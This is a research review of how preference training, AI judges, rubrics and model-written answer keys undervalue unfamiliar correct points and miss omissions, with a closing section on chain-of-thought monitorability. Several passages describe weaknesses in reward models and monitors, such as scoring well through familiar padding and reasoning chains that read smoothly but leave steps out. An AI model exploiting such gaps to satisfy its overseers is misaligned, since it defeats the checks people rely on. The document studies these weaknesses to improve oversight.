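| 90% | 95% | 2.94 | 83% | over 99.9% |

When only 2% of raters notice the missing warning, training barely reduces the omission at either setting of β. When 10% notice, a heavy penalty (high β) still leaves most answers incomplete, while a light one (low β) amplifies the small preference until most answers include the warning. Training can therefore magnify a rare complaint about an omission in the same way that it can magnify a mild dislike of unfamiliar points.

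That holds only if the reward model can detect the complaint. It takes about 19,600 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even split. The HelpSteer analysis had 28,283 pairs across all subjects. In the first section's invented table, 36% of raters objected to the unfamiliar point. If they always chose the version without it and the rest chose at random, that version would win 68% of the time, and about 60 comparisons would be enough to detect the preference.

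Reward models also generalize across topics, which may widen this difference. Odd remarks about coughs, taxes and gardening may have something in common, such as an unexpected combination of words, so a reward model could learn from scattered objections to score odd remarks lower on any topic. Missing considerations have less in common, because each depends on the question. Ratings could still train the reward model to favor thorough answers, but a model trained against it can score well by adding familiar padding. This account of how reward models generalize is a guess. Researchers could help test it by training a reward model on the ratings from the experiment proposed in the previous section.

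Lang and colleagues tried correcting the problem by building the raters' beliefs into the reward model. In four toy settings, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, while the corrected version found it in three. The correction required knowing exactly what raters would believe when they saw each log. Applying it to omissions would require knowing which facts each annotator had never heard of.

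### Typical text may simply be better

Text to which a base model assigns low probability is often bad. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) encountered this problem in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* when they tried to produce pairs of equally good short stories that differed only in predictability. Sampling the model's words more randomly made the stories less predictable, but it also made some of them incoherent. In one, a map shows a river, but a character then says the river is missing from the map.

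The two researchers also tried pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read four pairs from each method without knowing which story was more predictable, and chose the more predictable one as better in 6 of the 8. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to establish much, but in this sample a rater who preferred predictable stories would usually have picked the better one.

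Matching the HelpSteer pairs on correctness doesn't remove this problem. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organized or more complete, and the base model may assign a higher probability to that one. Length could also affect the estimate of α, because raters tend to like longer answers and the main analysis used typicality as its only predictor. Some of the measured α is therefore probably a reasonable preference for better writing.

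*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and on which of four preference datasets the pairs came from. This comparison didn't hold quality equal either, so the preferred answers may have been more probable partly because they were better.

The matching could also hide a bias against unfamiliar content. If annotators mark a strange but true claim as incorrect, the answer gets a lower correctness rating. The analysis then no longer treats it as equal to an answer without that claim, and either compares it with less accurate answers or leaves it out. As a result, α may largely exclude the penalty that matters most here, the one for a true point that a rater takes for an error. A better test would have independent experts rate correctness and ordinary annotators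 rate helpfulness.

### Other reasons why models lose variety

Typicality bias should make a model's answers more alike after preference training. Answers often do converge, but much of the change happens before that training begins. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of an open model, Olmo 3, from the same base model through each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers; in DPO, it learns from preference pairs; and in the final stage, it learns from rewards that a program can check. The researchers generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

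| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Final stage | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while imitating examples from just two other models, before any rater had compared its answers. The Instruct model learned from more varied sources and lost less in fine-tuning, but then lost 23% in DPO. Preference training can therefore reduce variety, though it had little left to remove in the Think model.

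Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that a narrower range of correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions, around 60% on mathematics and less than 10% on one coding test. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than using a single answer, because the most frequent answer tended to be the misconception.

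Results from Zephyr also suggest that both fine-tuning and preference training make a model's answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* groups ten answers to each of 200 questions by similarity of wording at each stage of training. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main cause because the share of questions with only one group of answers rose from 1.5% to 4% at that stage. But that is a rise from 3 questions to 8, and the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at both stages. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible explanation, which is that fine-tuning selects a range of answers and preference training then concentrates probability within that range.

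Fine-tuning can make a model's output more or less varied. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that four models came close to the variety of the people surveyed when fine-tuned on enough human survey answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four were 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely as people to give the same answer twice. On coding problems, some models began with too much variety, and fine-tuning reduced it. These findings are compatible if a model takes on roughly the variety of its training examples. Springer and colleagues' examples were less varied than the base model's own writing, while Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people.

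GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the RLHF objective. With a small β, almost any difference in reward concentrates the model on the highest-scoring answer, whatever the reason for that difference. If two answers have exactly equal rewards, training preserves their original ratio, so the rarer one stays rarer. This explains how variety can disappear without any typicality bias. It doesn't imply that the model will settle on a conventional answer, since raters who preferred surprising answers would push it towards those instead.

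Checking whether preference training makes text more conventional is therefore a better test of typicality bias than checking whether it makes answers alike. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable two small models' stories were to an unrelated base model. Compared with the stories at the start, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after DPO, so DPO hadn't made them more conventional. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern, with reductions of 9.2% and 7.0%. This counts against the idea that preference training causes models to write conventionally, at least for short stories.

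They also tested whether training changes which stories a model prefers when it judges other models' writing. If preference data favor typical text, a model trained on them might learn to favor it too. Each judge was asked which of two stories was better, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

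Neither result is strong evidence about human raters. Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 supplied the preferences, and the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct also included pairs that a GPT model had judged. Researchers study these models because their developers release every training stage, but a fairer test of typicality bias in people would be to train the same model twice, once on human choices and once on AI choices about the same pairs, and compare how conventional each version's writing became.

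### Getting rarer answers back

Raising a probability to a power can make it tiny but never zero, so the formula predicts that rare answers survive training. Several studies support this. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) concludes from about 1.1 million poems by 16 models that models can write varied poems but usually don't. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a claim in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models' metaphors for time fall into two groups. In its own sample, 80.5% of 750 responses compared time to a river, but the rest included comparisons to glaciers, candles and pickpockets. Many of the less common metaphors came from responses that offered several. Among responses that used only one, 85% compared time to a river.

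Schaeffer and colleagues also question how *Artificial Hivemind* measured sameness. It treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that two responses had converged, but 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas scored that high too, just because they answered the same prompt. Real response pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody can tell how much of it is unusual without human answers to the same prompts.

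Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. A user who asks for a joke about coffee tends to get the same joke every time. The user can instead ask for five jokes along with the probability of each, which encourages the model to give more varied answers. On an automatic measure of diversity from 0 to 100, the method raised scores for poems from 11.4 to 21.9, for stories from 22.2 to 34.7 and for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5. An AI judge's quality scores fell by one to three points out of 100.

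It isn't clear how much the probabilities add. Asking for five items without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of the gains in diversity. The probabilities made a bigger difference when humans rated stories. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, raters gave 2.74 to stories requested one at a time, 2.76 to stories from a plain list and 3.06 to stories from a list with probabilities.

Other studies find limits to this approach. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several varied responses at once increased variety, but not to the base model's level. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for a story to which it would give a probability below 10%, the result was less predictable than an ordinary story in only 11 of 29 pairs. Zephyr is small, and Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from their method. But Zephyr mostly responded with melodrama about apocalypses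 and last phone calls, which suggests that a model's attempt at an unusual answer can be quite conventional.

A list of five answers can show a user a rare consideration, but the user still has to recognize it as correct. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the training reward. Every answer that scores above a chosen threshold receives the reward of a common good answer, plus β times the log of how many times rarer it is. In the example with the 80% and 20% answers, the rarer one would gain β ln 4, and both would end up equally likely. In their experiments, this improved the quality and variety of outputs from language and chemistry models. The method helps only answers that score above the threshold, so a correct point that raters have marked down as an error would not benefit.

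## Automated judges and rubrics in the overseer's place

Language models now do much of the rating that people once did, and developers also use them to write the tests, answer keys and rubrics that determine which answers earn a reward. A model can process a long document in seconds and draw on more facts than most annotators know, so it might detect gaps that people miss and recognize points unfamiliar to them. So far the evidence that models detect gaps is weak, and few studies have tested how they rate claims that are true but unusual.

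### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve this by comparing the two versions. The best model had an F1 score of 71.2, where 100 is a perfect match. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.

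Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the researchers had inserted. They scored around 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code changes, far above their scores for deleted lines.

| F1 score for finding deleted lines | Poems | Poems, gaps marked | Code changes | Code changes, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
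| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models draw information from other positions in a text. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, gives the model no position to attend to. Fu and colleagues tested this by putting a "missing line" marker at every gap, and all three models improved.

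This supports the attention account only modestly. A marker shows the model where to look, which would help any reader, and the models still missed many deletions in the code changes. The comparison with insertions is a bit unfair, since an inserted line from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem partly because of its subject. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do much better. But Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can notice a missing argument or piece of evidence, because their task only tests whether it can find deleted text when it also has the original.

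### Missing facts in clinical notes

The clinical-note study by Fox and colleagues is closer to real oversight, because the judge is given a transcript and a note and has to work out which facts the note should contain. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. However, they have released their notes, prompts and benchmark judgments, and Composo's own judge did as badly on omissions as the others.

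Making the benchmark's 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks.

The researchers built eight judge designs by combining three two-way choices. They asked the judge whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and in half the designs they also asked whether the note left out anything important. The judge either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers. They then measured how often each design scored the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing would get 0.5.

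The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on errors that added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs had no instruction to look for omissions, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the other four had one and still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap when the researchers switched from a GPT judge to a Gemini one.

Judges did worse when they saw a note without its clean version, as they would in practice. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes-or-no designs that asked about omissions flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of clean notes.

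### Why rewording and voting failed

Composo's own judge had the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes under every wording. Its ability to tell a flawed note from its clean counterpart rose only from 0.518 to 0.556.

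In another test, telling a judge to also check for completeness made it flag more texts without making it any better at telling flawed texts from correct ones. The researchers used 300 medical texts in which physicians had labelled errors, all of them wrong statements rather than omissions. With the added instruction, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%.

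Voting has a similar limit because it cancels out only random mistakes. If a judge consistently misses the omitted allergy, running it seven more times mostly repeats the failure. Voting over eight runs raised the best design's score on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634. An automatic prompt optimizer, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the better versions, improved that design by 0.004 on new consultations, far less than the variation between runs.

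### Listing the facts first

Splitting the question "is anything missing?" into many smaller ones helped. In the multi-step version, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the roughly 38 that remain. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

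The single-call version came from the prompt optimizer. One of the optimizer's prompts told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. That prompt had seemed useless because the judge had no room to reason before answering, but it worked once the judge was given that room.

| | Tells omission from clean twin | Tells added or altered content from clean twin | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
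|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List then check, several steps | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List then check, single call | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both versions still miss most incomplete notes. The single call finds more of them and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the multi-step version, but its only warning is a score below 10. The multi-step version identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it immediately. When the removed fact was still restated elsewhere in the note, the single call flagged 4 of 57 notes and the multi-step version flagged none, though these notes are also the least deficient.

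Having a list explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. A single omission has little effect on an overall score. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, compared with 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes by average coverage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% with the same number of false alarms.

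More reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's score on omissions, from 0.570 to 0.670. But the judge improved more at spotting added and altered content, so the gap widened.

The multi-step version's focus on omissions makes it miss invented content. Its score for telling notes with added or altered content from their clean versions was only 0.661, because a made-up symptom doesn't lower the share of listed facts that a note covers. Fox and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check for unsupported statements. But a checker that ignores everything outside its list also doesn't penalize correct points that nobody expected. Adding the second check could reintroduce that penalty if it rejects whatever its source doesn't mention, rather than looking for evidence that a statement is false. The single-call version caught almost all the added and altered content, so a judge can catch omissions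 without missing inventions.

These numbers come from notes with one planted error each, and they changed a lot on real notes from three commercial scribes. The multi-step version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of those apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% and 5.2%.

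### Learning what belongs on the list

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI-written summaries of patient records leave out important facts. It uses a small model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in the summary. Clinicians wrote the training summaries themselves, mostly before language models were in wide use. For a new admission, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences and asks a language model whether the AI-written summary covers each one.

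Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 admissions, and the top ten from a system that used a language model to judge importance. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the first system and 3.3 from the second. The improvement is sizeable, but requiring only one clinician to agree is a lenient standard, and each suspected omission came with a short AI-written explanation of its context.

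Because the method learns which facts clinicians usually include, it will tend to rank a fact low if clinicians habitually overlook it. Lin and colleagues can therefore find departures from normal practice more easily than gaps in normal practice itself. To catch those gaps, a reviewer needs a list from another source, such as a guideline or a specialist.

### Reviewing an answer key

When a model writes an answer key and leaves out a correct answer, a checker that relies on the key will treat that answer as unfamiliar and penalize another AI for including it. If the key to the question about a dry cough lists only asthma, infections and stomach acid, the checker will give no credit for ACE inhibitors, or will mark them wrong.

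Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested whether a model reviewing such a key would notice wrong or missing words. Each key listed the words that can express a given meaning in the lexical database WordNet. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, deleted two valid words from others and left the rest unchanged, then asked models to correct them.

Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the added words but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, restored 37.5%, but it also added an average of 5.5 unlisted words to keys that needed no correction. Some of these additions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks, but many were clearly guesses.

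Chen and colleagues therefore compared how often a stronger model, GPT-5.1, found a planted error with how often it made the same type of edit to a correct key. They also gave it an easier task with 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", where it could find any omission by checking each word.

| Planted error | Found it | Made that type of edit to a correct key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
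| Wrong word added, rule task | 94% | 64% | +30 points |
| Valid word deleted, rule task | 64% | 54% | +9 points |
| Wrong word added, synonym task | 86% | 65% | +20 points |
| Valid word deleted, synonym task | 57% | 84% | −27 points |

On the rule task, the 9-point difference for omissions is compatible with no ability to detect them (95% interval −1 to 20). The correction is rough and understates the model's skill, because the model got credit for a find only if it named the right word, whereas any addition to a correct key counted as a false alarm. The −27 points surely don't mean that it was worse than random guessing at finding synonyms. The ordering is more reliable than the numbers, since GPT-5.1 did better on added words in both tasks.

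If reviewers mostly remove entries, each round of review makes an answer key stricter, because they delete wrong entries without adding missing ones. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that wrote school test questions, where a commercial AI grader attributed 316 key errors to omissions and 33 to wrong inclusions. The grader confirmed only a quarter of its failing verdicts on such questions when it graded them again, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

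### Correct programs that fail the tests

A test suite checks a computer program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with expected outputs. Chen and colleagues had models write suites for 164 programming problems, then ran the suites on 1,560 programs known to be correct and 904 known to be wrong. Suites written by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, while rejecting at least 94% of the wrong ones. The same models did well when asked directly whether a program was correct, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90.

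These suites rejected conventional programs as well as unusual ones, and accepted the benchmark's own reference solution in only 20% to 39% of cases. In a closer look at suites from the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran properly but expected the wrong output from the reference solution. Other suites required behavior that wasn't in the problem statement, such as raising an error for a certain input. The 19% to 42% figure therefore mostly measures how badly models work out expected outputs, and provides little evidence of how they treat unfamiliar programs.

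A later comparison isolates unfamiliarity better. The researchers kept only the suites that accepted the reference solution and ran them on correct programs from different sources. Suites written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly rejected 1.0% of correct programs by Qwen models and 6.4% of correct programs by models from other families. All of the programs passed the same strict tests, so the most likely reason for the increase is that the suites required incidental features of Qwen's programs. The comparison covers only 34 suites, but it is one of the few measurements of how much an unfamiliar style counts against a correct answer, and the effect here was small.

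The strongest models in the study had the same problem with writing test suites. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote suites that accepted 36% and 44% of correct programs, respectively. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the share accepted by Opus's suites from 49% to 79% but didn't help GPT-5.1. When the task was to list words that satisfy a simple rule, reasoning nearly eliminated both models' errors. Reasoning seems to help most when the model can apply a known rule to each candidate in turn.

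### What a flawed key costs in training

To measure the harm from incomplete keys, Chen and colleagues trained models on two tasks with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. One task was to name a word with a given meaning, and the other was to name a number that fit a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 divisible by 3 or 5. They trained one copy of the model with a key written by Qwen2.5-14B and another with the full key, and repeated each comparison six times.

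| Share of answers that were correct | Valid answers in the model-written key | Before training | After training on the model-written key | After training on the full key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Numbers | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |

Using the model-written key instead of the full key lowered scores by 18.5 percentage points on words and 1.9 on numbers, and the full key gave better results in all 12 comparisons. The result for numbers is more trustworthy because anyone can compute exactly which numbers qualify. For words, the researchers scored answers with the same WordNet lists they had used as the full key, which gave the second copy an advantage.

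A weak model can learn something even from a flawed word key, as the table shows. But when the researchers trained a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on the same key, its score fell from 74.0% to 70.1%. The smaller model that wrote the key probably knew fewer of the valid words than the larger one did. People worry about this situation in overseeing more capable AI, but here too some of the loss could come from valid words that WordNet doesn't list.

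Words missing from the key explain only part of the harm. The key also contained wrong words, and before training about a quarter of the answers it rewarded were invalid according to WordNet. Only about 11% of the model's valid answers went unrewarded, because the model tended to give common words, which the key usually included.

Correct answers that the key omitted made up 11.2% of valid answers before training and 12.1% afterwards, although Chen and colleagues had also predicted that training would drive them out. This counts against the idea that a model quickly learns to avoid whatever its overseer fails to recognize. But the training made only one pass through the data. Under the RLHF formula from the previous section, with β at 0.1, a reward of 1 for listed answers and 0 for the rest would eventually make an unlisted answer about 22,000 times rarer relative to a listed one. Nobody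 has shown how close a longer run would come to that.

### Discarding bad checkers

Developers can catch most bad test suites by running the reference solution first, because those suites reject it. For the four Qwen models, discarding every suite that failed this check cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to 1–5%, but left only 20–39% of the suites.

Developers can also repair many of the other suites. Chen and colleagues replaced each wrong expected output with the one the reference solution returned. This raised the usable share of the 14-billion-parameter model's suites from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. So the model had chosen good test inputs but was bad at working out the correct outputs.

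Both methods require a known correct answer, which is often what the developer is trying to obtain. They also protect mainly against errors that affect that answer. For the cough question, a key that accepts "asthma" would pass the check but could still reject ACE inhibitors. A better check would include a few unusual correct answers, since a key is most likely to omit those.

### Judges and familiar text

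Many LLM judges work without an answer key and rely on what they learned in training. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes of several such judges and identified a pattern they call familiar knowledge bias. When a question involves an idiom or a well-known fact, judges tend to favor a response that repeats the familiar version over one that does exactly what the user asked. They wrote test cases for this and five other biases, choosing patterns that fooled most of the judges they tried. The tests show that the bias exists in models of that period, but not how often it affects ordinary ratings.

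Another of the six biases could favor unfamiliar content. Judges gave too much credit to responses with specific details, such as citations, numbers and technical terms. "ACE inhibitors" might therefore impress a judge more than "some blood pressure pills" would, much as irrelevant neuroscience can impress human readers. Park and colleagues trained judges on pairs of responses in which the more appealing one was wrong, and this reduced the judges' biases. Developers could try the same with pairs in which the better response contains a true but little-known point.

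According to Nik Khah and Bahreini, Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that automated judges score predictable text higher than human raters do. In 2026, Tutone and colleagues found that a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to the less predictable style of human stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini's own small judges showed a much weaker preference for predictable text. For an average pair of stories, the untrained OLMo-2 model favored the more predictable one by about 2 percentage points, and Zephyr's judges favored the less predictable one slightly, if at all.

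Rewarding originality to offset a judge's taste for the familiar is risky if the judge can't tell originality from nonsense. In the same study, every judge could tell a story from the same words in random order when asked which was "better". When asked which was "more creative", every judge that had been through post-training failed this test, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. These models had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

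### Rubrics and points nobody foresaw

A rubric can make a judge rely less on taste, but whoever writes it must then anticipate what an answer might omit. Chen and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues, who showed that rubrics written by models are much worse than those written by people, and that models struggle with writing the criteria rather than applying them. This fits Chen and colleagues' own finding that models are better at judging a candidate answer than at listing all the valid ones.

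How a rubric treats an unforeseen point depends on its design. Suppose an answer about the dry cough already meets every criterion, and the AI is deciding whether to add a sentence about ACE inhibitors. As in the first section's invented table, the judge objects to the point 40% of the time and otherwise accepts it. The marks below are also invented.

| Rubric | Expected change from adding the point |
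|---|---|
| Fixed list of criteria that doesn't mention ACE inhibitors | 0 |
| The same, with 1 mark off for irrelevant or unsupported content | −0.4 |
| Fixed list, with 1 mark for any other correct and relevant point | +0.6 |
| Both the deduction and the extra mark | +0.2 |
| ACE inhibitors listed as a criterion worth 1 mark | +1 |

A rubric can discourage, ignore or reward the same sentence. A plain fixed list with a length limit will push out unusual points. Only a rubric that rewards the sentence also penalizes leaving it out, because an answer that omits ACE inhibitors misses a mark it could have earned.

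A mark for "any other correct point" can reward false claims. If the judge can't tell the true remark about ACE inhibitors from the false one about vitamin C, it gives both 0.2 marks under the fourth rubric, and the AI learns to add plausible guesses. The extra mark is only safe if the judge checks each claim against a reliable source before awarding it.

Rubric authors can also look for points they hadn't foreseen by collecting considerations from many answers before grading starts. If a model mentions ACE inhibitors in 5% of its answers, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent answers mentions them. If preference training has already reduced that 5% to 0.3%, as in the earlier example, the chance falls to about 6%. It therefore makes sense to collect answers from several models, and from versions that haven't yet been through preference training.

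Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by having models list the valid answers ten times and combine the lists. The combined lists contained 43% to 55% of the valid answers, compared with 28% to 42% for a single list. But they also contained many more wrong answers, and when each model filtered its own combined list, the result was no better overall than a single attempt, so somebody other than the model that wrote the answers had to decide which to keep.

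Broader criteria may be an easier solution. An answer that names ACE inhibitors meets the criterion "mentions a medication that can cause a cough" even if the rubric's author was thinking of a different drug. In the task with simple rules, three Qwen models got F1 scores of at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the qualifying words. The researchers had given them the rule, which makes this far easier than working out what a good medical answer should cover. A broad criterion also requires the judge to know more, such as whether a particular drug can cause a cough. But people and models are both better at answering questions about something on the page than at thinking of what is missing.

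## Readable chains of thought: what is shown and what is left out

An overseer may find a model's chain of thought hard to follow. When OpenAI published reasoning excerpts from a case of misbehaving AI agents, it put "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, presume that the originals looked too hard to read. A chain can also be easy to follow but incomplete. Most readers will be satisfied with one that moves smoothly from a dry cough that gets worse at night to a diagnosis of asthma, even if it never mentions the patient's blood pressure drugs.

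Readers notice their own confusion more easily than a missing step, so if overseers' reactions shape how models reason, those reactions will probably do more to make chains of thought readable than to make them complete.

### Scoring legibility and coverage separately

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility and coverage separately in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the chain contains every non-trivial step that person would need to reach the model's answer. A language model grades both from 0 to 4, and its instructions include worked examples about finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4.

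| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only takes the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Complete reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Describes seeing the numbers in clouds and hearing the answer from a bird | 2 | 2 |

The grader scores only chains for difficult questions that the model answered correctly. On an easy question, the model may not need its chain, and the text could be a justification produced after it had settled on an answer. Chains that are long-winded or take a wrong turn can still get full marks if they contain the necessary reasoning.

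Emmons and colleagues first checked the grader on a chemistry problem. They damaged a good chain of thought by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until the scores matched their expectations. They then damaged many real chains automatically. Encoding the text or mixing languages cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage scores but often left legibility scores intact.

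These checks show that the grader detects deliberate damage, but not that people would give the same scores. In the worked examples, the chain about clouds scores one point lower on coverage than the second row, although their arithmetic is almost the same. Coverage is supposed to be independent of legibility, but the chain's strange style seems to have lowered its score. This is a single example, but the grader is supposed to learn from it.

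| | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

The scores are high, but a small shortfall in the average can reflect gaps in a much larger share of chains. Coverage is scored in whole marks out of 4, so Qwen3's average of 95.3% could mean that 19% of its chains lost a mark. The equivalent figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2.5%. Both figures would be lower if some chains lost several marks. The grader noted that Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step, or claimed to remember a textbook result without explaining it. GPT-OSS sometimes gave a final answer that its chain had never mentioned.

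All five models scored lower on coverage than on legibility, and four of the five still did when Emmons and colleagues used a different grader. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may well differ.

A high coverage score doesn't rule out omissions in the wider sense, because the grader checks whether the chain supports the model's answer. A chain that correctly diagnoses asthma can get full marks without considering any drug. If the diagnosis is wrong because the model overlooked the drug, the chain is not graded.

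### What readers make of reasoning traces

Human readers are much less comfortable with these texts than the automated scores suggest. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four types of reasoning trace, or chain of thought: the original output of DeepSeek-R1, a summary of that output in under 100 words, an explanation written afterwards, and a short trace that was correct by construction. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and the explanation, while a program picked out the relevant facts and produced the short trace.

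They fine-tuned four small models on each type to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using facts in a passage. Training on the original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

Bhambri and colleagues also recruited 25 people online for each type of trace. Each person read five questions with answers and traces, then rated the traces on a five-point scale. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 125 rather than 100, but *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which describes the same design, also has four groups of 25.)

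| Average rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The traces that were best for training were the ones people liked least. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should stop expecting the same text to train models and explain answers to users. That seems reasonable for this task, but the questions needed only one or two facts, so a long trace was bound to look excessive. On a hard problem, readers might welcome the extra steps.

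In the second row of the table, people who read summaries of under 100 words reported fewer gaps than people who read the long traces, even though the summaries almost certainly contain fewer steps. Omission neglect predicts this, but some readers may also have taken "gaps" to mean abrupt jumps, which are common in R1's wandering style. Either way, asking people whether a chain is complete seems a poor way to measure its coverage.

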